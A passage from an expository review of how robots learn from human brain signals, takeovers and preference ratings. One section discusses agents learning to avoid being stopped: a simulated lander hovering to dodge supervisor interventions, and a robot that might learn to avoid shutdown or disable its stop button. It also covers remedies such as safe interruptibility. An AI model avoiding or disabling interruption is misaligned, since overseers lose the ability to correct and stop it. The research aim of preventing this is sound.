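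With a perfect decoder, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong actions is 2. With h = 0.7 and f = 0.2, a right action earns +0.6 on average and a wrong one −0.4, so the gap shrinks to 1. The right action still earns more, so a robot that tries both actions often enough will learn to prefer it. Iturrate and colleagues conclude that a decoder only has to do better than chance.

That is true in principle, but a poor decoder makes learning very slow. The table assumes a decoder that is equally accurate for right and wrong actions. The last column shows how many times the robot must try each of two actions before the gap is twice its standard error. At that point, the wrong action has about a 2 per cent chance of looking better by luck.

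| Decoder accuracy | Gap in average reward | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.96 | 7 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 15 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 48 |
| 56% | 0.24 | 137 |

These numbers are for a single choice in a single situation. A robot that faces many situations needs more data, unless it can generalise from one to another.

*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found a similar decline with live decoding. Seven people watched a simulated wheeled robot find its way around obstacles. Signals from the five people whose decoders were 60 to 67 per cent accurate helped the robot learn, but the other two people's decoders, at 56 and 57 per cent, were not accurate enough.

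Akinola and colleagues also limited the damage that decoder errors could do. They collected about 1,000 decoded responses from each person in 25 minutes and trained a model to predict which actions the person would consider right. This model guided the robot's early exploration, but the reward came from the task itself: +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. Once the robot had found the goal often enough, it could learn without the model and overcome the model's mistakes. The task was still simple, since the goal never moved and the starting point varied by only 20 centimetres.

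Single alarms are unreliable when errors are rare, as they are with faces. Suppose 11 per cent of actions are wrong, as in the decoder training for the gesture experiment, and the decoder again flags 70 per cent of wrong actions (h = 0.7) and 20 per cent of correct ones (f = 0.2). Then 1,000 actions produce 77 real alarms and 178 false ones, so 30 per cent of alarms are real. For a beginner that gets half its actions wrong, 78 per cent of alarms would be real. A robot that undid its last move at every alarm would therefore make more unnecessary corrections as it improved.

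Decoder errors can also make a detour more rewarding than going straight to the target. Suppose an attempt ends when the arm reaches the target, and the arm is one step away. With h = 0.7 and f = 0.2, stepping onto the target earns +0.6. Stepping away, coming back and then stepping onto the target earns −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = +0.8, so the detour is the better choice if later rewards are hardly discounted. With a perfect decoder, both routes would earn +1. A low discount factor makes the direct route better again. At γ = 0.4, the detour is worth about −0.06, compared with +0.6 for the direct step.

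### Correct but surprising actions

False alarms from a brain decoder, like winces at fast movements, can mislead the robot if some correct actions trigger them more often than others. This is likely, because Iturrate and colleagues describe the error-related potential as a response to actions that do not match the person's expectations. Suppose a robot arm reaches around the back of a mug to avoid a crack that the observer can't see, and this triggers an alarm 80 per cent of the time. The average reward for the move is 1 − 2 · 0.8 = −0.6, which is lower than the −0.4 for an ordinary mistake. The arm would learn to avoid the correct move, and further training would reinforce the error.

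Customers' reactions to the coffee robot's second cup carried the same kind of risk. Familiar mistakes could cause the opposite problem, because an observer who comes to expect an error may respond to it less strongly, which gives the robot a milder penalty for repeating it.

Some evidence suggests that the response is more than surprise at a rare event. Iturrate and colleagues' decoders stayed about equally accurate as the devices progressed from random moves to mostly correct ones. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also cite a study in which error-related potentials still appeared when 80 per cent of actions were wrong. But in the reaching task, every step towards the target was visibly correct, so the experiment can't show how a decoder would treat a correct move that looked like a mistake.

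### Simulated arms and replayed brain signals

Two studies from 2025 tried a harder task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up an object among obstacles and take it to a goal. Both used classifiers trained offline and replayed a public set of EEG recordings from 12 people, rather than decoding the responses of a live observer. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, those people had pressed a key to indicate a direction and watched a robot turn its head, sometimes the wrong way.

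These people never saw the simulated arm, so their recordings can provide information about its moves only if a program matches them to the moves, for example by replaying an error response after a bad move. The program must therefore already have a way to identify bad moves. The studies can show whether an arm can learn from a signal as noisy as EEG, but not whether people watching the arm would produce a useful signal.

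In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the brain signal contributed a reward of 1 − p, where p is the decoder's estimated probability of an error. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts, compared with 54 per cent for an arm with a dense, hand-designed reward and none for one with only a sparse reward. Results for the two successful methods varied widely, with standard deviations of about 40 percentage points.

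The other study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), multiplied 0.5 − p by a weight and added the result to the sparse reward. Here p is the estimated probability of an error, so the added term is negative when an error is likely. With the sparse reward alone, the arm succeeded 22 per cent of the time. A weight of 0.3 raised this to 37 per cent, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest that a large weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious.

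The first study, however, used the same recordings and a similar task but got its best results with a weight of 0.7, the highest it tried. The best weight evidently depends on details such as the reward formula and the length of training, so engineers would have to search for it. This is easy in simulation, but at the pace of the physical cube arm, a single training run of 250,000 steps, as in the second study, would require someone to watch for over four hours.

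Good results are not guaranteed in simulation either. In an experiment by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues with 12 people and four standard simulated control tasks, a model learned to predict rewards from brain responses. The decoders were about 70 per cent accurate, but programs trained on these predicted rewards did worse on every task than programs trained on explicit answers from people.

### Blood flow and value estimates

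In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) also used recorded brain activity and a simulated arm, but the brain activity was recorded during the arm's own moves. Using a public dataset, they analysed blood-flow signals, measured by functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), from 21 people who had either watched the arm fetch and place a cube or steered it themselves. A new arm then learned from the recorded moves and the brain signal that accompanied each one.

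Santaniello and colleagues compared three uses of the signal. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference compared with learning from the same moves without it. The signal helped modestly when used to decide which recorded moves the program should revisit more often, and most when used to adjust the estimated action values, Q(s, a). They believe adjusting the action values works best because it influences the policy most directly.

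Their formula suggests another explanation. It adjusts each quantity by its average for the class of move the decoder predicts, such as "optimal", and scales the adjustment by the decoder's confidence. If success is rare, good and bad moves earn almost the same immediate reward, so the adjustment hardly distinguishes them. Their action values differ more because they include later success.

To check that the improvement came from the brain signal, Santaniello and colleagues added noise to the decoder's output. The more noise they added, the closer the results fell to those without the signal. The signal helped when the arm received it at the start of training or once the arm succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, but not later.

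The decoders had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72 with two classes of moves, but only 0.47 to 0.50 with three. Their training labels reflected what a near-optimal policy would have done, not what the person thought of the move. If someone disliked an efficient but alarming swing of the robot's arm, the decoder would have learned to classify that reaction as approval. The decoders also used four-second windows, but the blood-flow response takes longer than that to appear. Santaniello and colleagues name this delay as a problem for future work.

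### Judging a surgical robot

People may respond differently when judging a robot's action takes some thought. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people without surgical experience 1,000 short clips of a robot arm practising on a model torso. The arm had to press a rod against a marked place on an organ or move the rod along a line. In 35 per cent of the clips, it missed or pressed too lightly. The participants silently judged each action as good or bad while the researchers recorded their EEG.

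The usual error-related potential did not appear. The responses to good and bad actions began to differ after about 440 milliseconds and stayed different until almost the end of the two-second recording. Decoding worked best on the signal from 1.35 to 2 seconds after the clip began, where the AUC was 0.67, and earlier stretches gave 0.60 or less. If the decoder's scores for good and bad actions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.67 corresponds to an accuracy of about 62 per cent. By the same calculation as in the table, a robot would have to try each of two actions more than 30 times to tell them apart.

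Lingelbach and colleagues point out that participants had to check several things, including the position and pressure of the rod, which may explain the slow response. A delay of a second or two is acceptable for training but could be too long for stopping a dangerous cut. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the decoders may have detected people's responses to small lights on the organs, which went out when the arm pressed hard enough. No robot learned from the signals, and a surgeon might respond differently from the volunteers.

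### What is missing on physical robots

The physical arms in the reaching and gesture experiments made one distinct move at a time, so the start of each move marked when the decoder should check for a response. An arm wiping a table moves continuously, without such starting points. The studies that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues review include live detection of error responses without a marked starting point, while people interacted with a physical robot. A decoder can therefore scan the EEG continuously, but the robot did not learn from the responses. Gradual errors are harder to detect because, in one experiment with a cursor, they produced no clear pattern of their own, although a detector trained on sudden errors could still detect them.

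Brain responses also carry little information about how bad an error is. When four people watched a physical robot arm make large and small errors, a decoder distinguished errors from correct moves about 80 per cent of the time but could not distinguish large errors from small ones. The facial expressions of the Robotaxi's observers had the same limitation. A robot trained this way might receive the same reward of −1 for breaking a cup as for putting it down slightly off centre.

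The equipment is another obstacle outside the laboratory. Iturrate and colleagues asked participants to blink and move their eyes only during rest periods. In the 2017 gesture experiment, the researchers had to exclude two of the nine people who used the physical arm, one because a sensor cable was loose and the other because the EEG cap slipped when the person moved. Someone cooking beside a robot would move much more than these participants did. Some decoders work for new people without calibration, but they are usually less accurate.

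For many of these tasks, a button would probably work better. Iturrate and colleagues' volunteers could have pressed one at each wrong move, without a cap or 25 minutes of decoder training, and their presses would probably have been right far more than 74 per cent of the time. Brain signals make most sense for people who can't easily press a button, such as those with paralysis, but there is little evidence from this group. Only one of the reinforcement-learning studies that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list included a participant with a disability. That person had a spinal cord injury and helped train a device for opening and closing the hand. The decoder read their responses correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for an uninjured participant.

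## What does a robot learn when the observer steps in?

When an observer takes over a robot's controls, the robot can learn that its preceding behaviour was bad and what it should have done instead. Many methods use only the correction and train the robot to imitate it. The takeover itself can also serve as a penalty. Physical arms have learned precise insertion tasks in under an hour with the help of such penalties. The main risk is that a robot with no other reward may avoid takeovers by avoiding the task.

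### A penalty for the step before a takeover

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue for learning from the takeover itself. They give the example of a safety driver in a self-driving car who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to stay out of such situations. Their method gives the robot's last step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, and it needs no other reward.

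Discounting carries the penalty back to earlier steps in weaker form, so the robot learns to avoid the steps leading up to a takeover as well as the final one.

The observer doesn't have to steer well, but they do have to step in at informative moments. Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to take over when the robot is about to do something clearly worse than they would do themselves:

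P(takeover) = β if Q(s, observer's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here Q is the observer's judgement of how good each action is, δ is the shortfall they tolerate, and β is their reliability, which Luo and colleagues set at around 0.95. Under this assumption, and if the observer would never interrupt their own steering, they prove a limit on how far the trained robot falls short of the best possible policy:

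shortfall ≤ min(J, S) + δ · ε / (1 − γ)

S is the shortfall of the observer's own steering, J is the shortfall of the policy they judge the robot by, and ε is how often the robot acts differently from these two. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, the last term is only 0.04. The corresponding limit for imitation has S in place of min(J, S), so an observer who steers badly but judges well could train a robot to do better than they can.

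Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing matters by comparing this simulated observer with one that took over at random. The table shows the results for the least skilled observers, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

| Simulated task | Observer's own score | Robot's score, informative timing | Robot's score, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 |
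| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 |

Random timing did less harm in the hopping task, perhaps because the robot could still learn from the movements recorded during takeovers.

The method also worked on a physical arm with a practised human operator, whose timing was evidently good enough. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success.

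### When people actually step in

The eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* didn't fit this assumption well, because they tended to take over after progress had stalled, not after a single bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured progress as the change in the state's value over the last k steps, using values from a well-trained policy:

progress = V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k})

For example, a gripper might hover over a mug for several seconds, making no single bad movement, until the observer loses patience and takes over. RLIF would put its −1 reward on the last moment of hovering, which was no worse than the moments before it. Discounting passes some of the penalty back to earlier moments, but the robot needs more takeovers to learn where the problem began.

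The robot's progress explains only part of when people step in. On held-out recordings, a model based on progress identified 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a model based on the quality of single actions. But only 17.5 per cent of the moments the progress model picked were real interventions, against 11.4 per cent for the other model. The study's procedure may also have encouraged the link between progress and interventions, since participants were introduced to the intervention protocol and then stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

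In a second experiment, four people supervised robots that learned by six methods. RLIF failed to learn either of two simulated tasks, one within 8,000 steps and the other within 12,000. A method that learned from takeovers without penalising them also failed, so poor timing may not explain RLIF's failure.

The corrections were even less reliable. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant, where chance would give 50 per cent. After a typical corrective action, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for people's full demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it started.

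These figures probably understate people's skill somewhat, because they compare each correction with a single trained policy. An observer who reaches for the left side of an object may have a good plan, even if the trained policy would grasp the right side. But a correction from a different plan can still confuse a robot that is halfway through its own. This is a good reason for the robot to learn from the fact that someone stepped in, and not only from what they did next.

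### Spreading the penalty over earlier steps

If the trouble starts before the last step, a designer can penalise several steps. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, reduce the task reward r of the last few steps before a takeover:

new reward = r − λ · ρ^i, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

Steps are counted back from the last one, which has i = 0. Here λ is the largest penalty, ρ is the decay and I is the number of steps. With λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and three steps, the penalties are 0.5 for the last step, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the first. Earlier steps get smaller penalties because they are less likely to have caused the takeover, which is a simple form of credit assignment.

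Res-HIL penalises only the first few takeovers in each attempt. Suppose an arm needs ten takeovers before it succeeds and earns a reward of 10. With the penalties above, each takeover subtracts 0.875, so ten would subtract 8.75 and nearly cancel the reward. If only the first two count, the total penalty is 1.75 and success remains clearly worthwhile.

The experiments used much smaller penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, and only for the first two takeovers. Success earned 10 and failure −2. The arm took seven steps a second, so the three penalised steps covered less than half a second. That is shorter than the kind of stall *Q-OIL*'s participants reacted to, so discounting again has to discourage the rest of the stall.

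Iavorskaia and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate 20 demonstrations and then froze it. They trained a second policy to adjust each of the first policy's commands, using the task reward, the penalties and the operator's corrections. Training took 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for each of the others. The table compares the success rates with those of HIL-SERL, which also learns from takeovers but retrains the whole policy and doesn't penalise takeovers.

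| Task on a physical arm | Imitation, 20 demonstrations | Imitation, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Routing and plugging in a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Routing and plugging in a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

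The penalty explains only part of this success. On the easy peg task, the full system reached 100 per cent success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92 per cent after 30 minutes, and the operator still had to keep stepping in. Without the imitation of human actions, it reached only 20 per cent. The operators' actions therefore contributed more than the timing of their interventions, although the imitation term also covered the original demonstrations. The operators also followed a clear rule. They took over when they expected failure, damage or a departure that the arm couldn't recover from, and let go once it could recover.

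Even skilled operators fumble at first when they take over a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot's whole body and both hands. Operators often hesitate or pull a hand back while they adjust to the robot's posture. *ROVE* therefore places its penalty of −500 at the end of this adjustment, not at the moment of takeover. It does not discount future rewards, so the penalty counts in full against everything that led up to it, including the operator's fumbling.

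Over three rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. A robot that only imitated the corrections did worse than the policy it started from and often moved hesitantly. *ROVE* also learned from videos of people doing the tasks, so the gains can't be attributed to the placement of the penalty alone.

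### What silence means

The observer does nothing for most of a training session, and RLIF treats this as approval. In their proofs, Luo and colleagues replace the penalty with a reward of +1 for every step without a takeover, which leads to the same policy. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues had earlier built a method on the idea that an expert also evaluates the robot by not intervening.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model why people hold back. Suppose a household robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person who expects the robot to hit the jar is more likely to step in. They are also more likely to do so if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and if taking over is easy. The model combines these three influences:

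P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, person's action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c)

The expectation is over what the person thinks the robot will do, because they have to decide before they see it. The difference between the two Q values reflects the stakes, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ turns the result into a probability: 2 per cent at −2, 50 per cent at 0 and 98 per cent at 2. If the person's action is better than the robot's expected action by 3 for the glass jar and by 1 for the plastic one, the model gives:

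| | Easy to take over (c = 1) | Hard to take over (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Glass jar | 98% | 50% |
| Plastic jar | 50% | 2% |

When a robot is handling a glass jar and the observer has the controls at hand, the observer's silence is strong evidence that the robot is doing well, but it is hardly any evidence if the jar is plastic and the controls are in the next room.

MILE trains two neural networks, one for how the person would act and one for what the person expects the robot to do, because the robot knows neither. Together, the networks learn to predict when the person will take over, and the first also learns to match what the person then does. Both also learn from the moments when the person doesn't step in. On a physical arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts, while methods based on imitation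 barely improved.

In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. But the model uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover, as *Q-OIL*'s participants seem to have done. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people predict the robot accurately, and they set c by hand for each task.

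The model has no term for inattention, which can matter as much as effort. Suppose 20 per cent of the robot's moves near the glass jar are bad. The person's own action would be better by 3 than a bad move and no better than a good one, and they predict the robot's moves correctly. Silence then lowers the probability of a bad move from 20 to 0.7 per cent if c = 1, but only to 11 per cent if c = 3. If c = 1 but the person watches only 60 per cent of the time, silence lowers the probability only to 10 per cent, so a robot that took this person's silence for approval would be far too confident.

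The effort of intervening is a practical constraint. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured an average human intervention rate of 54 per cent when people trained a robot arm on five tasks with HIL-SERL. Their own system, in which software decides when to help the robot and when to hand back control, reduced this to 0.77 per cent. That saves people a great deal of work, but it again changes what their inaction means, because the software may have stepped in first.

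### The incentive to avoid being stopped

Penalising a robot when an observer takes over rewards it for not being stopped, whether or not it does the task. Under RLIF, an arm that never moves earns 0, the highest possible total, as long as nobody interrupts it.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) produced this failure in a simulated lunar lander. A program acted as the supervisor and stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander, trained with RLIF, learned to stay away from the ground.

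Their explanation is that takeovers only rule policies out. Only the best policy is left if the supervisor stops every action except the best one, but a huge number remain if the supervisor stops just a single bad action. RLIF's reward is then no higher for landing than for hovering endlessly.

Human observers may partly close this loophole. *Q-OIL*'s participants stepped in when progress stalled, so an arm that hovered to avoid a takeover would soon have provoked one. The risk is greatest when the observer intervenes only to prevent damage, for example with an emergency stop button, and not when the robot fails to make progress.

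Another solution is to give the robot a separate reason to do the task. In Res-HIL, an attempt that succeeds after two takeovers earns about 9.8 before discounting, while one that fails without any takeover earns −2, so hovering doesn't pay. Pronovost and colleagues instead keep the robot close to an earlier policy that already has some idea of the task. At each step, their method maximises

−P(takeover) − ω · D(new policy, earlier policy)

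where D measures how far the two policies differ and ω sets how much this matters. The lander then learned to land. This works only if the earlier policy contains useful information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues deliberately started from a policy that had learned only to avoid takeovers, its success rate stayed near 50 per cent. They tested all this with simulated supervisors, not people.

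A robot can learn to avoid being stopped even if nobody penalises it for being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for a trip outside falls from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. In the worst case, a robot could learn to disable the stop button.

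Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping interruptions out of what the robot learns, so that it acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, not as part of its environment. With this approach, Q-learning, the method that trained the arms with brain signals, needs no change. It bases the value of a trip outside on the best action available there, which is carrying a box for a reward of 1, even if the person shut the robot down before it could pick one up. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so it would count the shutdowns and halve the value of the trip. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

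The proofs for these two methods assume a limited number of states and actions. They also require that the robot sometimes gets to finish what it was doing, because it can't learn the value of carrying a box if someone stops it every time. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the same can be done for methods that adjust a policy directly, as COACH does.

They also want to prevent the opposite incentive, in which a robot seeks interruptions. *Q-OIL* gives a bonus to the steps in which a person is steering, to encourage the robot to explore what the person did. With ordinary learning, the bonus would spread back to the steps before the takeover and reward the robot for getting stuck. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by learning two sets of action values. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other includes only the task reward, and the method uses it to value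 everything after the current step, so the bonus can't spread backwards.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution assumes the robot already has a correct reward for its task. RLIF has no such reward, so if it ignored interruptions it would have nothing to learn from. Res-HIL could do without its penalty, because it also has a reward for success and values the next state by what its own policies would do there, much as Q-learning does. But on the easy peg task, it learned more slowly without the penalty.

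## How well do people rate a robot's whole performance?

People's ratings of complete attempts are good enough to train a physical robot. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had a person judge after each attempt whether a robot arm had opened a drawer. The arm's success rate rose from 10 to 90 per cent with these judgements as its reward. People's comparisons between attempts can also rank policies about as well as a much larger evaluation. But the two largest comparison studies described here don't report how often two people agree about the same attempts, and they offer little evidence that people's ratings match physical measurements.

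### Labels, scores and comparisons

A success label records only whether an attempt succeeded, but deciding this can take several judgements. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence asked raters to assess several aspects of each attempt and combined the answers into one label. An attempt at making espresso succeeded if the robot completed every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee.

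A progress score also gives credit for partial success. Lee and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5. The right-hand column shows this scale applied to a robot that has to put a cup on the top shelf with the handle facing right.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters for the goal | The cup is where it started |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The cup is slightly nearer the shelf |
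| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The cup is on the wrong shelf |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet | The cup is on the top shelf, but the handle faces left |
| 5 | All requirements met | The cup is on the top shelf and the handle faces right |

The scale covers only the final state, so an arm that fumbled for a minute can still score 5.

Progress scores may also be easier for a reward model to learn than success labels. Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, using labels from the simulator instead of people. They trained one model to predict success, one to predict progress on a continuous scale, and one to predict progress in five levels. Policies that learned from either progress model did nearly as well as policies given perfect success labels, while those that learned from the success model did clearly worse. Lee and colleagues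 chose five levels because people find them easier to apply consistently than a continuous scale.

In a pairwise comparison, a person watches two attempts at the same task and decides which was better. The person doesn't need a rating scale, and shifting standards, like those seen with the virtual dog, are less of a problem because the same person judges both attempts at about the same time.

### From comparisons to scores

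The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each policy a score s and assumes that people prefer policy A to policy B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β = 1. If two policies have equal scores, people prefer each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, people prefer the policy with the higher score 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 per cent of the time.

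To rank policies, a program finds the scores that make people's choices most probable. If people preferred A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate is that A's score is 1 higher than B's. If they also preferred B to C in 73 of 100, A's score is 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that people would prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that a single number can describe how good a policy is.

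The Elo system, familiar from chess, applies the same formula after each comparison:

new s_A = s_A + K · (y − P(A over B))

y is 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if they preferred B, and K sets the size of the adjustment. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 0.1 and A ahead by 1, a win for A raises its score by 0.027, while a loss lowers it by 0.073, because a loss is less expected.

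The same formula can train a reward model. Instead of one score for each policy, a neural network gives a score r to each recorded attempt, and training adjusts the network to reduce

L = −log P(preferred attempt over the other)

If the network gives the preferred attempt a 2 and the other a 1, the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the scores, the loss is 1.31, so training raises the preferred attempt's score relative to the other's. The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. A model trained only on comparisons therefore has no fixed score at which an attempt counts as a success.

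### Comparing robots at seven sites

Engineers usually compare policies on a fixed set of tasks and try to keep the lighting, camera angles and objects the same each time. These conditions are difficult to reproduce in another laboratory, and the tasks cover few of the situations a general-purpose robot will meet. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose the scenes and tasks themselves. Each institution had the same kind of robot arm, mounted on a movable table.

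For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, such as to put toy ducks in a mug, and runs the first policy. They then restore the scene as closely as they can and run the second. Afterwards they give each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, choose the policy they preferred by their own criteria, and explain why.

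The evaluators see only a network address for each policy, so they don't know which ones they are testing. This matters because an evaluator may have built one of the policies. A laboratory earns one comparison for its own policy for every comparison it runs, which gives competitors a reason to take part. Order or appearance could still influence people when the names are hidden, and Atreya and colleagues haven't tested whether the ranking would hold if evaluators deliberately gave misleading answers.

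The ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions, but here nearly every comparison involved a different task. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each task belongs to one of several hidden groups. Within group t, policy A succeeds with probability

q_A = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t))

where τ_t is the difficulty of the group and ψ_A,t allows for A being unusually good or bad at such tasks. People prefer A if it succeeds and B doesn't, which has probability q_A · (1 − q_B). The model averages this over the groups, weighted by how common each one is. An extended version also allows for ties.

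Suppose A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and neither has any special strengths. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A succeeds and B fails 39 per cent of the time, and only B succeeds 14 per cent of the time. On a very easy task, with a difficulty of −3, these figures are 5 and 2 per cent. Both policies nearly always succeed, so the task gives little evidence of which is better. A program estimates the task groups and their difficulties from people's preferences alone. With the default setting of 60 groups, it fits more than 500 numbers to a few hundred comparisons, so it relies on penalties that keep the policies' scores and special strengths small.

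### How good the ranking was

Evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task and gave them progress scores, for a total of 4,284 attempts. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by average score and used this as the reference ranking. They then compared RoboArena with a standard evaluation of 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy.

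RoboArena's ranking matched the reference better than the standard evaluation's did, and the version with task groups matched it best. About 100 comparisons, or 200 attempts, were enough for a good ranking, while the standard evaluation needs 308 attempts for seven policies.

This is good evidence that a modest number of comparisons can substitute for a much larger evaluation. But the reference came from the same evaluators' progress scores on the same tasks, including the attempts they had compared, so it was not an independent measurement. The standard evaluation used other tasks, which put it at a disadvantage. If the evaluators all overlooked the same kind of flaw, such as scratches on a mug, both the ranking and the reference would contain that error.

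People's preferences also depend on more than the result. In 11 per cent of comparisons, the evaluator preferred a policy whose progress score was equal to or lower than the other's. One evaluator preferred a policy that moved a computer mouse on the first try to one that dropped it too early and had to pick it up again. Another marked a policy down because it kept grabbing a cup after putting it on the table. In a third comparison, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver as instructed, but the evaluator preferred the one that had at least brought the cloth close to a nearby banana. A reward model could learn from this choice that one attempt was better, but not that both had failed.

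### Judging simulated videos

Setting up a physical scene takes much longer than judging the result. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this setup by having people watch simulated robots. From a video of a physical robot, their software estimates the camera's position, builds three-dimensional models of the objects, and recreates the scene in a simulator. Several policies can then attempt the same task from exactly the same starting point, which an evaluator with a physical robot can only approximate.

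| | RoboArena | RobotArena ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Physical attempts that they set up | Pairs of simulated videos |
| Who judges | Evaluators at seven academic institutions | Online workers who passed a quiz |
| Policies | 7 | 6 |
| Comparisons | 612 | 8,749 |
| Main check on the ranking | The evaluators' progress scores for 4,284 attempts | Progress scores from an AI model |

Jangir and colleagues recruited the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker first had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly, which someone picking one of the two robots at random would do about 5 per cent of the time. For each later pair, workers described what both robots had done before choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The researchers required written reasons to keep people attentive, which is harder online than in person. They found that this also made judgements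 more accurate, though they don't say by how much.

They ranked the policies with the Bradley–Terry model but left out the ties, which can exaggerate small differences. Suppose people compare policies A and B 100 times, call 90 of the comparisons a tie and prefer A in eight of the other ten. The model then puts A ahead by about 1.4 in log-odds, which implies that people would prefer A 80 per cent of the time, although they saw no difference in most comparisons.

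The human ranking of the six policies was identical to one based on progress scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model that can interpret video. But Gemini was also given the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator. When it had only the images, which are all a camera in a kitchen would provide, its scores for individual attempts matched people's less closely.

Jangir and colleagues compared the simulation with the physical world on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two of the three policies they tested succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the simulation would match the physical world on tasks that depend on precise contact, such as plugging in a charger, which current simulators reproduce poorly.

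### Agreement between raters

Neither Atreya and colleagues nor Jangir and colleagues report how often two people made the same choice about the same pair of attempts, and this can't be inferred from the Bradley–Terry scores. If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, they may disagree about what they saw, or they may agree completely and A may have done worse in 27 per cent of the comparisons. Several people would have to judge the same recordings to separate these explanations, which would be cheap with online videos.

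The reason ratings differ matters for training. If the robot's performance varies, more attempts will give a better estimate of how good it is. But when people disagree because some want speed and others want gentleness, more ratings will only make the average of their preferences more precise, and that average may suit neither group.

### From one label to thousands of actions

HIL-SERL, the method that Iavorskaia and colleagues compared with their own, uses a very simple reward model called a success classifier. People provide camera images of success and failure, and a neural network learns to tell them apart. The network then supplies the reward while the arm practises, so nobody has to label every attempt, but each new task needs a new set of examples.

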